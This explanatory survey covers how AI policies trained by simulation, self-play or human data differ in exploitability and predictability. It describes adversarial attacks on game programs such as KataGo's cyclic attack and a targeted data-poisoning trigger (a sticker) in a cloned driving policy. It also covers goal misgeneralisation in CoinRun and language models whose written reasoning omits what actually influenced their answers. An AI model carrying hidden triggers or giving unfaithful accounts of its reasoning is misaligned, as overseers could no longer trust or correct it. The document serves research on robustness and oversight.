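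Zhou and colleagues tested another model, LingBot-VA, on five tasks that involve containers. Such errors occurred in 40 of its 44 failures and in 19 successful attempts. In some of those successes, the can may simply have landed back in the basket. No policy in these tests had learned to exploit the bug. But RL in such a simulator could discourage careful placement, because a correct action sometimes earns no reward. *SimpleVLA-RL* trained on one of the affected tasks, stacking two bowls.

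Other studies differ on whether the policy needs to keep imitating its demonstrations during RL. In *VLA Model Post-Training via Action-Chunked PPO and Self Behavior Cloning* (2025), a standard RL algorithm without a cloning term was unstable, and performance collapsed on roughly half of the simulated tasks. With a cloning term and ten demonstrations, average success reached 93%, compared with 70% for imitation alone with ten demonstrations and 89% with 100. *SimpleVLA-RL* improved performance without a cloning term, but it used a different algorithm and different tasks.

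Newer methods put more weight on efficiency. *PolicyTrim* (2026) rewards a robot for finishing in fewer steps and trains it to plan longer sequences of actions at a time. *ExToken* (2026) is designed to make exploration more efficient. Either could make shortcuts more common. A robot that carries out a longer sequence before looking again will also react later if someone reaches into its path.

Success rates cannot show this kind of risk. Zhou and colleagues mention one test that could, SafeVLA-Bench, which reports cases where a policy completes its task but breaks a safety rule. The test still relies on the simulated physics being correct.

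### Can simulated accidents make a policy safer?

The best argument for simulation is that mistakes there hurt nobody. A robot that starts with random movements could injure someone or destroy itself within minutes, so it can hardly learn from scratch around people. In a simulator, it can fall a million times while it learns to recover.

Simulation can also supply dangerous events that demonstrations almost never include. A policy that only copies careful drivers has little chance to learn what to do when a crash is about to happen. At an average of 30 km/h, the 52 days of driving in Waymo's training set would cover about 37,000 km, which would include one or two crashes at the estimated human rate of one per 24,800 km. At the same rate, GIGAFLOW's 1.6 billion simulated kilometres would include about 65,000 crashes.

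This is a strong reason to use simulation, but a weaker reason to use only simulation. Developers check a simulator mostly against ordinary behaviour, because that is what they have recorded. Its predictions are more likely to be wrong in a skid, a fall or a collision, which is where the policy depends on them most. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* therefore combines many simulated trials with a small number of real ones to estimate how a policy will perform in the world.

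Demonstrations can also make real practice less dangerous. The π\*0.6 robots could practise in the real world, without a simulator, because training on human demonstrations had already made their behaviour sensible, and a person could step in when it was not.

A policy also learns from simulated accidents only about the kinds of harm that the simulator can represent, and the wheelchair's simulator could not represent tipping over.

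## Which training route gives policies that are harder to exploit?

Researchers have not shown that either training route gives policies that are harder to exploit. Attackers trained to exploit self-taught policies have beaten several of them, including a superhuman Go program, but the researchers did not run the same kind of attack on comparable policies trained on human data. Self-play can also produce policies that are hard to exploit, at least in games small enough to check. A policy's strength in ordinary games poorly predicts how it does against the opponent best able to exploit it, and its training opponents strongly affect how exploitable it is.

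### Measuring the worst case

For two-player zero-sum games, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2026), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, define exploitability as

expl(π) = ½ × [ max J(σ₁, π₂) − min J(π₁, σ₂) ].

J is player 1's average score, which is also player 2's average loss. π₁ and π₂ are the policy's play as player 1 and as player 2. The maximum is over every possible opponent σ₁ playing as player 1, and the minimum is over every possible opponent σ₂ playing as player 2. The result is the average score of a perfect attacker who plays half of the games as each player.

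Averaging the attacker's results over both seats cancels any advantage the game gives to one seat. In Dark Hex, players try to connect two edges of the board without seeing each other's pieces. On a 3 × 3 board, a perfect first player always wins. A perfect policy therefore loses when a perfect attacker moves first and wins when the policy moves first, so its exploitability is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. For the earlier rock-paper-scissors player who throws rock half the time, the formula again gives 0.25.

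In games as large as Go, researchers can only find a lower bound on a policy's exploitability. They do this by training an attacker against a frozen copy of the policy, called the *victim*. Because the victim is frozen, it is part of the attacker's environment, which makes this a one-player problem that standard reinforcement learning (RL) can handle. In a balanced game scored 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, an attacker that wins 97% of the time gains an average of 0.94 per game, out of a possible 1.

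The bound can be close to the true exploitability or well below it. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained attackers in games where they could also calculate exploitability exactly. In two small games, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice, neural-network attackers found between 86% and 97% of the true exploitability. In a larger poker game, their attacker found only 69% of the true exploitability of a policy that always calls.

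Timbers and colleagues trained a chess program by self-play. The attacker learned to beat a version from early in training but none of the later ones. The researchers suspect that it never won a game against the later versions and so had no reward to learn from, although those versions may instead have been more robust. A failed attack is therefore weak evidence that a policy is safe.

Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a weakness is to find. A strong chess program with a single losing line is as exploitable as a program that resigns on the first move, because a perfect attacker always beats both. Timbers and colleagues suggest measuring how much training the attacker needs as well as how often it wins.

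### Why practice against copies is not enough

In a symmetric zero-sum game, every policy averages zero against a copy of itself, so that score doesn't measure exploitability. For example, a rock-paper-scissors player that always throws rock draws every game against its copy but loses every game to a player that always throws paper.

Self-play trains each new version to beat the current one, but the versions can cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, the best reply to rock is paper, to paper is scissors, and to scissors is rock again. Each version beats the previous one by the largest possible margin, yet each has the maximum exploitability of 1.

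Training against the average of all past versions breaks the circle, because a learner that has met rock, paper and scissors equally often gains nothing by favouring one of them. A newer approach keeps only the current copy as the opponent and damps the learning. One such method, which Rudolph and colleagues tested, chooses each new policy to maximise

Σ π(a) × q(a) − λ × D(π ‖ ρ) − (1/η) × D(π ‖ π_old).

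Here q(a) is the average score of action a against the current copy, and ρ is a fixed reference policy, often random play. The step size η limits how far one update can move the policy. The middle term has the same form as the KL penalty towards a human anchor, except that ρ replaces the human anchor.

When a rock-paper-scissors policy is close to equal play, each update with η = 0.3 and no reference policy moves it about 1.5% further from the equilibrium, so the distance grows to about four times the original after 100 updates. With λ = 0.1, each update moves it about 1.5% closer, and less than a quarter of the distance remains after 100 updates. The method does especially well in rock-paper-scissors because the equilibrium is exactly random play, which is the reference policy here. In most games the reference pulls the learner away from the equilibrium, so developers can reduce λ during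 training.

### Attackers that win by playing badly

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, attacked simulated robots that another team had trained by self-play against randomly chosen older versions of their opponents. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The blocker trained by self-play won 47% of games. An attacker trained against the runner won 86%. It never stood up but lay contorted on the ground, and the runner failed to get past. The attacker needed less than 3% as much training as the runner.

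To find out why the attacker won, the team replaced the opponent's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical value. Without this information, the runner beat the attacker 99% of the time, but its losses against the normal blocker rose from 47% to 78% of games. This suggests that the attacker had won almost entirely by influencing what the runner observed, rather than by getting in its way.

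Blockers that moved at random or applied no force won less than 1% of games, so the attacker's success came from finding particular positions to which the runner responded badly, not just from unfamiliar behaviour. Further training against this attacker protected the runner from it, but a new attacker, trained in the same way, beat the runner by physically interfering with it.

All of these victims had learned from opponents that were trying to play the game properly. Human opponents might have added variety, but few people would think of lying down to stop a runner. The experiment included no policy trained on human data, so it did not test whether such data would help.

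### The cyclic attack on Go programs

A much stronger victim, the open-source Go program KataGo, was no harder to exploit. KataGo learned by self-play, much as AlphaGo Zero did. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained attackers starting from random networks, first against early versions of KataGo and then against stronger ones. The attackers' tree search used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies.

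The first attacker beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without search, by getting it to pass too early, when the scoring rules for computer Go favoured the attacker. Training the attacker took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. Timbers and colleagues had found a similar weakness in their self-taught Go program, and noted that human players would have removed the dead stones and given the program the win. An attack that depends on such a rule is therefore weak evidence about how well the program plays Go.

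Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, and trained another attacker using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. This attacker found a more serious weakness. It lets KataGo form a large ring of stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's network estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture.

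The attack still worked when KataGo used search. KataGo lost 97% of games when it simulated 4,096 continuations per move, which makes it much stronger than any person. It lost 72% with ten million, which can take more than an hour per move on a good home computer. Yet the attacker plays so poorly that amateurs beat it.

People can carry out the attack too. Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned it from the attacker's game records and won more than 90% of games without computer help against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. Pelrine even won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, a handicap that would normally make a professional unbeatable.

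KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals had used it for practice and analysis. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited this weakness before, although people could do so easily once an attacker had shown them how.

Other players have since used cyclic attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai and FineArt. The first three follow the AlphaGo Zero approach and learned without human games. FineArt is a closed commercial program from Tencent, so it is harder to establish how much it learned from human games. None of the four is known to have started from human games, so these cases cannot show whether doing so would have helped.

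### Three defences that failed

A novice can learn to defend against the cyclic attack in minutes, so a superhuman Go program should be able to learn it too. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three ways of teaching programs this defence.

From December 2022, KataGo's developers tried to defend it against cyclic attacks by starting a small share of its self-play games, at first 0.08%, from positions in which such an attack was under way. The original attacker never beat the resulting program, but after Tseng and colleagues trained the attacker further against that program, it won 92% of games. This further training took 8% of the compute used for the defence, and the attacker only had to vary its old strategy slightly.

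The second defence was a nine-round arms race in which the team trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. Each new KataGo usually beat all earlier attackers, but the final version still lost to new ones. One of these had never played against any of the intermediate versions and was trained with less than 5% of the compute used for the defended program.

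The table shows how often attackers beat KataGo. Tseng and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman with 64 simulated continuations per move.

| KataGo's defence | Attack | Continuations per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| None | Cyclic | 10 million | 72% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions, December 2023 | "Gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
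| Practice positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, final round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine-round arms race | Cyclic, newly trained | 512 | 81% |

The defences helped somewhat. Attackers won less often when a defended program searched more, and Wang and colleagues found that each gain in win rate took an attacker more compute than before the defence. They think that much more training of this kind might eventually make exploiting KataGo require too much compute to be practical. But training against one weakness may leave others in place, as shown by the "gift" attack, in which KataGo pointlessly lets its opponent capture two stones.

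For the third defence, the team replaced KataGo's neural network, which processes the board in small local patches, with a transformer, the type used in current language models. The new program played at a professional level but also lost to cyclic attacks, so the network type is unlikely to be the cause of the weakness.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the vulnerability, because an opponent with the same strengths and habits may never punish a faulty way of judging whether a group of stones is safe. This is plausible, but they did not test it by training a program on human games. Human Go players know how to defend a ring of stones, but a program trained to imitate them would learn this only if its recorded games contained enough such rings.

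### Superhuman at Diplomacy and still exploitable

DORA, the self-taught Diplomacy agent, shows the same gap between strength and robustness. Bakhtin and colleagues trained attackers against the version of DORA that had beaten top human players in two-player Diplomacy.

The best attacker against DORA started from copies of DORA's networks and continued with nearly the same training algorithm, changed to learn a best reply to DORA instead of an equilibrium. It won 90.5% of games. An attacker trained by a more standard RL method won 77.0%, and one that updated only its estimates of who was winning won 65.7%. If the team had used only the weakest attacker, they would have greatly underestimated how exploitable DORA was.

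Letting DORA search for additional actions during the game reduced the best attacker's win rate from 90.5% to 85.8%. Bakhtin and colleagues do not find the result very surprising. Both players move at the same time, so a safe policy has to mix its actions in the right proportions, while an attacker who knows those proportions only has to find a good reply. They attacked only the agent trained from scratch, not one that started from human games.

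### Where self-play holds up

If self-play always left large weaknesses, they should show up in games small enough to calculate exploitability exactly. Rudolph and colleagues wrote programs that do this for five such games, including versions of Liar's Dice, tic-tac-toe and Hex with hidden information. Each game has between 6 million and 27 million situations that a player can tell apart.

They then compared seven learning algorithms in about 7,000 training runs. Three were general *policy-gradient* methods, which directly raise the probability of actions that score well. These used plain self-play, with a bonus for varied play and a limit on the size of each update. Other methods built up a collection of past opponents or were designed to find equilibria. The general methods usually had the lowest exploitability, and none of the more elaborate methods outperformed them.

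This is good evidence that self-play does not always lead to an exploitable policy. It also suggests that some of self-play's poor reputation comes from badly chosen settings, because good results in these games needed a larger bonus for varied play than one-player problems usually do. But every run lasted only ten million steps, and a game on a 3 × 3 board has far fewer positions where a weakness could go unnoticed than Go does.

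The same ideas work in Stratego, a much larger game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of more than 10³³ possible ways. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, trained an agent called Ataraxos by self-play from scratch. They began with a strong pull towards random play and large updates, and reduced both over time. When they weakened the pull too fast, the agent improved quickly at first, but its play lost variety and often became easy to exploit.

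Ataraxos played 20 games over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time Stratego world champion. Niemeijer knew that the agent would not adapt, had time to prepare between games and earned an extra $100 for each win. Ataraxos won 15 games, lost one and drew four.

An expert with a financial reason to look for weaknesses is a better test than an unsuspecting opponent, but a much weaker test than a trained attacker. Gleave's attackers practised for 20 million steps, and DORA's human opponents failed to find what its trained attacker found. The Stratego result shows that Ataraxos is very hard for a person to exploit in 20 games, but its exploitability could still be high.

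### AlphaStar's human data and its league

AlphaStar, from DeepMind, is the most thorough attempt to combine human data with protection against exploitation. It plays *StarCraft II*, a real-time video game in which two players build armies and fight. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, by Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, describes how the team first cloned human play from 971,000 recorded games. They then improved the clone with RL, using a KL penalty throughout to keep it close to the original clone, and sometimes rewarded the agent for following a build order taken from a human game.

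To measure what each use of human data contributed, they trained simplified versions on one map and rated them against a fixed set of test agents.

| Use of human data | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| None | 149 |
| Cloning only, no RL | 936 |
| RL starting from the clone | 1,020 |
| The same, with a KL penalty | 1,400 |
| The same, with rewards for human strategies | 1,540 |

Running RL from the clone without the penalty added only 84 rating points to cloning alone. Including the penalty added another 380. Vinyals and colleagues think human data helps because random exploration would almost never produce the thousands of steps needed to build and use a new kind of unit. But these ratings measure strength against a few opponents and don't show which version would be hardest for a trained attacker to beat.

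The protection came from a *league*, a growing collection of agents and their frozen past versions. The main agents play against themselves and the rest of the league. They meet difficult opponents more often because an opponent they beat with probability x gets a weight of (1 − x)ᵖ. With p = 2, an opponent that an agent beats half the time gets 25 times the weight of one it beats 90% of the time.

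Other agents in the league, called *exploiters*, are trained only to find weaknesses. Main exploiters train against the current main agents, and league exploiters look for strategies that beat the whole league. Neither type needs to play well against other opponents. When an exploiter finds a weakness, the main agents encounter it in training and can learn to correct it.

A league of main agents alone scored 6% on a measure of how well the whole league resists exploitation, where higher is better. Adding main exploiters raised the score to 35%, and adding league exploiters raised it to 62%. Human data was available in all three cases, so the gain came from the exploiters. Human data and a KL penalty had not been enough without them.

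The league's exploiters also use human data. They start from the human clone and return to it from time to time, so they can try a new specialised strategy without first relearning the game. We therefore can't tell from the league how exploiters would work without human data. A league trained without it would need another source of competent attackers.

The final AlphaStar agent ranked above 99.8% of human players on the game's official servers. It played under anonymous accounts, and Vinyals and colleagues point out that the tests did not measure how well it would resist opponents who could study it over many games. Nobody in these tests trained a new attacker against the final agent.

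### How to attack a clone

A clone copies people's weaknesses, such as playing rock too often in rock-paper-scissors. An attacker may not need access to the clone, because anyone with similar recordings can train another clone and practise against it. BRBot, the Diplomacy agent from the human tournament, trained against cloned opponents in this way and then scored well above parity against real people.

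RL with a human anchor can remove much of this weakness, depending on the weight of the penalty. If the anchor is a clone that throws rock half the time, and the policy trains in self-play until it stops changing, the earlier formula for the best penalised policy applies. The reward for each action is its average score against a copy of the policy.

| Policy | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
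|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clone alone | 50% | 25% | 25% | 0.25 |
| Self-play, anchor with λ = 1 | 46% | 32% | 22% | 0.24 |
| Self-play, anchor with λ = 0.1 | 34% | 35% | 31% | 0.03 |
| Equilibrium | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0 |

A strong anchor preserves almost all of the human weakness, while a weak one removes most of it and still damps self-play enough to stop it from cycling. Real games are far more complicated, but the example shows why "trained with human data" is too broad a category for predicting exploitability.

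An attacker may also be able to tamper with a clone's demonstrations, a weakness that self-taught policies lack. On the narrow road, ten false recordings of drivers holding would raise the clone's rate of holding from 20% to 27%. A targeted version of this *data poisoning* is harder to notice. Suppose all ten false recordings show an oncoming car with an unusual sticker, and no genuine recording does. A sufficiently flexible clone will then hold almost every time it sees the sticker and drive normally otherwise.

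Ordinary tests would miss this because they contain no stickers. Later RL might not remove it either. If the sticker never appears in the simulator, the policy gets no reward for changing its response, and a KL penalty discourages change. Self-play from scratch avoids poisoned demonstrations, although someone could still tamper with its simulator or reward.

An attacker can probably exploit a policy trained by either route by changing its inputs. Small, deliberate changes to a picture can make an image classifier fail, and Gleave and colleagues cite similar attacks on policies trained by RL. Cloning uses the same kind of supervised training as image classification, so there is little reason to expect cloned policies to be immune.

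### What a fair comparison would need

None of these experiments trained attackers against two policies that differed only in whether they had learned from people. Most of the policies attacked were self-taught, partly because the strongest game programs are. The many successful attacks on self-taught policies therefore cannot show that human data would have prevented them.

The game Generals.io offers the closest comparison between the routes. Two players, mostly hidden from each other, expand across a grid and try to capture the opponent's base. An earlier agent, zero v3, was trained first by behaviour cloning from expert games and then by self-play in a small population. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a new agent trained from scratch against only its current self. The new agent beat zero v3 in 22 of 23 games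 and lost the other because of a connection failure.

That result favours the self-taught agent, but it measures strength rather than exploitability, and the two agents also differ in their networks, rewards and training methods. The new agent played 1,147 rated games over two months without changing, so regular opponents had a chance to study it. The player the community considers the best ever still lost 189 games to it and won 67. As in Stratego, nobody trained an attacker against it.

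A fair test would compare three policies in the same game with the same network, reward and amount of RL. One would start from a human clone, one would start from random weights, and one would keep a KL penalty towards the clone. Researchers would then train several kinds of attacker against each policy with equal computing power and report the win rate at every stage of the attack. They should also repeat the experiment from different random starts, because the same training method can produce policies with different weaknesses. Gleave's kneeling sumo wrestler, for example, won 88% of games against one self-taught victim and 45% against another.

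Without such a test, a developer cannot treat either route as a safeguard and has to attack the finished policy directly. The 0% in Tseng's first experiment also shows that the attacker must be free to adapt to the latest defence. Even after such an attack, the developer of a driving policy would have to judge whether an exploitable behaviour should be removed. Gleave and colleagues restricted their study to zero-sum games because the best policy in a cooperative task may be exploitable. For example, if a car always brakes to avoid a crash, other drivers can take advantage by pushing in. Training it to stop giving way would make it harder to exploit but more dangerous.

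## Which policies can people predict?

People who expect a policy to act as they would predict its next action correctly more often if it learned from human data, though in Go only by a few percentage points. This doesn't show whether a second training run would produce the same behaviour, or whether a policy will behave as expected in new conditions. Both seem to depend more on the task and on how varied the training situations were than on whether the policy learned from people.

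### Forecasting a self-taught Go program

Go players could try to predict a program's move by naming the move they would play themselves. In positions from their own games, this forecast is right whenever the program's first choice matches the move they played. The usual test of human-move prediction measures how often the two match, so it also estimates how often the forecast works. Realism scores for driving policies similarly measure how closely a policy's driving resembles that of people. These tests are only indirect evidence of what people can predict, because they don't involve people making forecasts.

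Silver and colleagues tested how often two networks of the same design predicted the moves in professional games. One had been trained to predict human moves from the KGS server, and the other was AlphaGo Zero's, trained by self-play for three days. The human-trained network's first choice matched the professional's move 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for AlphaGo Zero. The gap was only about five percentage points, although AlphaGo Zero had become the stronger player within 24 hours. Another version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, was stronger still and matched slightly more of the professionals' moves (51.3%), though its network was also twice as deep.

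The comparison may understate the value of human data, because the human-trained network learned from amateur games. It matched 60.4% of moves in amateur games it had not seen.

An average also doesn't show where the surprises occur. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered several corner sequences that professionals use, then later preferred variants that nobody had known. Beginners learn early about *ladders*, capturing sequences that can run across the board, but AlphaGo Zero learned them only late in training. Someone who watched it play well halfway through training would probably have assumed that it could already read a ladder.

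### Chess programs that predict people

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) built Maia, a chess program meant to predict people's moves rather than beat them, in *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*. They used the network design of AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught program for chess, Go and shogi, but trained it on human games from the website Lichess. They trained nine versions for skill levels from 1100 to 1900, each on 12 million games between players with similar ratings. The average rating on the site was about 1525.

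The researchers compared Maia with Leela, an open-source program that follows AlphaZero's self-play method, and Stockfish, which at the time combined search with rules written by experts. The test used about 500,000 positions at each skill level and left out openings and rushed moves. The table shows the skill levels at which some versions predicted moves best. Leela's version numbers are strengths on its own scale, not Lichess ratings.

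| Program | Learned from | Players it predicted best | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, searching 15 moves deep | Expert rules | 1900 | 41.1% |
| Leela 2700 | Self-play | 1400 | 40.2% |
| Leela 3200 | Self-play | 1900 | 46.0% |
| Maia 1100 | Human games | 1200 | 50.8% |
| Maia 1500 | Human games | 1700 | 52.2% |
| Maia 1900 | Human games | 1900 | 52.9% |

Every version of Maia matched the moves of players rated 1100 to 1900 more often than any version of Leela or Stockfish did. Each version of Maia was most accurate for players rated near the level it had trained on. Leela 2700 matched about 40% of moves whether the players were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900.

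Weakening a strong chess program did not make it play more like a human. Chess websites often create easier opponents by limiting how far ahead Stockfish searches, but the strongest versions of Stockfish predicted even weak players' moves better than most of the limited versions did. Developers therefore cannot assume that people will find a weaker version of a self-taught policy easier to predict.

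Search, as well as training data, may explain part of the gap between Maia and Leela. Maia chooses a move without looking ahead, and when McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg added a search of ten continuations, its accuracy at predicting human moves fell by 5 to 10 percentage points.

### How predictable are people?

Later programs predict human chess moves better, but they still miss more than four in ten. In *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) trained a program called Allie on 91 million games, treating moves like words in a text. Allie matched 55.7% of human moves, while the Maia model closest to the player's rating matched 51.6%. Allie also predicts how long people think, with a correlation of 0.70 between predicted and actual times. It resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the human player did, and in 0.1% of the others.

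In *Chessformer* (2026), Monroe, Eilender and colleagues reached 57.1% on the same test with Maia-3. They used the same basic network design for a version of Leela trained on self-play games, which helped Leela beat Stockfish in several tournaments. The design can thus be used both to predict people and to win, but each purpose took a separately trained network.

Accuracy also depends on who is playing. *Maia-2* (2024) replaced Maia's nine networks with one that takes the players' ratings as input. *Otter* (Kumar S, 2026) added the last 20 moves and the time left on the clock as inputs. The two programs were tested on different games, so the columns below are only roughly comparable.

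| Players' rating | *Maia-2* | *Otter* |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1600 | 51.7% | 53.9% |
| 1600 to 2000 | 54.2% | 56.8% |
| Above 2000 | 53.9% | 56.8% |

*Otter* was least accurate for players rated below 1100, at 49.5%. Monroe and colleagues suggest that accuracy for weaker players levels off near 50% because their play is easy to model but inconsistent. Strong players are more consistent, but the reasons for their moves are harder to learn, so better models still improve accuracy. Maia-3's largest improvement over Allie without search was for very strong players, at up to five percentage points.

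A program that accurately imitates inconsistent players is as hard to predict as they are, like the human-like car on the narrow road. It becomes easier to predict if it always plays its most likely move instead of picking moves at random with the same probabilities as the humans. Anyone can then predict its move perfectly by running a copy in the same position, without understanding the choice. This also works for a self-taught program that always plays its most likely move.

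Accuracy also depends little on whether a forecaster predicts rare mistakes. *Otter* systematically underpredicts blunders because it learned what players usually do. If a player blunders in three positions out of 100, a forecaster who always expects a sensible move will miss all three blunders and can still score well. When a policy drives a car, its rare mistakes might matter more than all its other decisions.

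### Human ideas inside AlphaZero

People may predict an unfamiliar policy better if they know what it responds to. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) looked for familiar chess concepts in AlphaZero's network, which was trained without human games.

They used *probes*, simple formulas that estimate a concept, such as king safety, from the numbers inside the network. For concepts measured on a scale, a probe has the form

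g(z) = w · z + b,

where z is the list of 16,384 numbers that one layer produces for a position, w gives each number a weight, and b is a constant. A penalty on the weights keeps the formula simple, so that the probe reads out what the network has calculated instead of working out the concept itself. The team scored each probe on new positions with

r² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average).

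A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0.

Many concepts were readable in this way. After 64,000 of the million training steps, a probe could estimate Stockfish's overall evaluation of a position with an r² above 0.75. Early in training, the main predictor of AlphaZero's own evaluations was the pieces each side had. King safety and the mobility of the pieces became important much later.

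Even some of the probe's errors made sense to a chess player. In each of the 12 positions where its estimate was furthest above Stockfish's evaluation for White, White could capture Black's queen.

These results show that the network contains information about human concepts, but they do not show that it uses the information as people do. People also cannot predict AlphaZero's next move just from knowing that it keeps track of king safety.

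Lisa Schut and colleagues went further in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) by looking for concepts that people did not already have. They kept a concept only if another AI program could learn it and a statistical comparison of AlphaZero's games with human games suggested it was new. Because such concepts have no names, the team taught them through chess puzzles.

Four of the world's top grandmasters tried the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions and part of its search, and then did better on positions that used the same concepts. So experts, at least, can learn to partly understand unfamiliar play. But the sample was small, and solving puzzles chosen to illustrate an idea is easier than predicting a whole game. Players may also find AlphaZero hard to anticipate because it evaluates positions as if both sides will play perfectly, whereas a person might set a trap.

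### Does retraining give the same policy?

People who have learned to predict one version of a policy may have to start again when its developers retrain it. But McGrath and colleagues trained AlphaZero a second time and found that human concepts developed in the network in a very similar way.

Policies with similar concepts can still make different choices, especially in games with many workable conventions. The two incompatible DORA runs, for example, could have learned the concepts of Diplomacy equally well but learned to predict different moves from their neighbours.

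Training that starts from human text is not fully repeatable either. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) trained a language model on Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who is secretly on the other side. All four training runs improved the model's ability to read the other players, but the size of the improvement and the length of the model's responses varied from run to run. A developer could have predicted that training would help, but not by how much, or how long the responses would be.

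None of these experiments compared how repeatable the two routes are. A fixed human anchor should make runs more alike because it pulls every run towards the same conventions, much as it kept Diplodocus accurate at predicting human moves.

### The coin at the end of the level

A policy can behave identically in every training run and still surprise people when conditions change. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied policies that remain skilful in a new setting but pursue the wrong goal there, a failure they call *goal misgeneralisation*.

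Their main example is CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player starts on the left and avoids enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. They trained agents from scratch with RL on a large number of computer-generated levels. The only reward was 10 points for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right. They then put the coin in random places. The agents still ran skilfully to the right-hand end, often straight past the coin. This happened consistently across training runs with different random seeds.

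The reward was correct and the agents had mastered the game. But "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not distinguish between the two rules, and a person watching the training could not tell which one an agent had learned. Adding more levels of the same kind would not have changed this.

Langosco and colleagues also give a formal test, which compares two explanations of a policy's behaviour τ in the new setting:

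p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R)

p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d)

Goal misgeneralisation can be defined by comparing two probabilities. The first is the probability of the behaviour if the policy were pursuing some reward, averaged over possible rewards weighted by their initial plausibility. The second is the same kind of average over policies that do not pursue any goal. If the first is higher on average but the policy earns little of the true reward, the policy has misgeneralised its goal. A robot that falls over in a new room has instead lost its skill. Langosco and colleagues consider a wrong goal potentially more dangerous, because a capable policy can use its skills to bring about very bad outcomes.

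A success rate can overstate how much of the intended goal an agent has learned. In a later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), a trained agent got the randomly placed coin in 59.1% of levels, but a baseline agent, used to estimate how often an agent picks up the coin in passing, got it in 55.5%.

A little variety in training can make a large difference. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in 2% of the training levels, agents pursued it much more reliably. In a training set of 100,000 levels, the two rules would disagree in 2,000. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that spreading the coins over the last fifth of the level was enough for an agent to find them anywhere.

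Other tasks needed more varied training. Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then placed it in a larger and larger area around the corner. The agents kept relying on location until that area was quite large. In another game, agents earned rewards for opening chests, and keys were scarce during training. When keys became plentiful, the agents collected all of them before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless.

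### Would human data have helped?

Recordings of people playing the original CoinRun levels would probably not have solved the problem, because people would also have run to the right every time to reach the coin. A clone of their play could have learned either rule, just as the cloned driver in an earlier example learned to brake in response to a dashboard light. Langosco and colleagues point out that a similar ambiguity is well known in *inverse reinforcement learning*, which tries to work out a person's reward from their behaviour even though several rewards can explain the same actions.

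Human data could help if it included levels with the coin elsewhere, or if the policy had already learned from other games that players collect coins. Broad collections of human behaviour vary in many ways that no developer planned, which is a good reason to expect some benefit. But these experiments did not include policies trained on human data.

Simulation has its own advantage here, since moving the coin in one level out of 50 takes almost no effort. But somebody must first notice that the coin never moves.

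### Reasoning that people can read

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives people another way to anticipate what they will do. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper from the Chinese company DeepSeek, compares two such models, R1-Zero and R1. Both started from the same base model, which had learned from a vast amount of text, much of it written by people, so neither was trained in simulation alone. But only R1 was trained on worked examples before reinforcement learning.

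R1-Zero had no such examples. Training rewarded it for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning in the required format. Its score on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. But its reasoning was often hard to read and mixed languages such as English and Chinese. The reward did not discourage this, since a correct answer earned the same reward whatever language the reasoning was in.

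For R1, DeepSeek first trained the base model on thousands of readable worked examples, including some R1-Zero outputs that people had tidied up. During RL, DeepSeek also rewarded the model for keeping its reasoning in one language, which made the reasoning easier to read but slightly reduced performance. R1 also went through further rounds of training, so comparing it with R1-Zero does not show how much of the improvement came from the examples.

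More recent work also suggests that readability depends on what developers reward. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (2026) concludes that the legibility of today's models is mostly a by-product of how developers train them after pretraining. Its example is GPT-OSS-120B, whose efficient, condensed reasoning is less useful to weaker models that try to build on it. The paper proposes rewarding legibility as well as correct answers.

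A model's written reasoning can be easy to read and still mislead people. *Of Chains and Gains* (2026) recounts earlier studies which found that models may leave out what influenced their answer, and that they often give the same answer when researchers cut the reasoning short. Rewarding correct answers improved accuracy but did not make the written reasoning more faithful. A person could therefore follow every step and still be wrong about what the model would do if one step changed.

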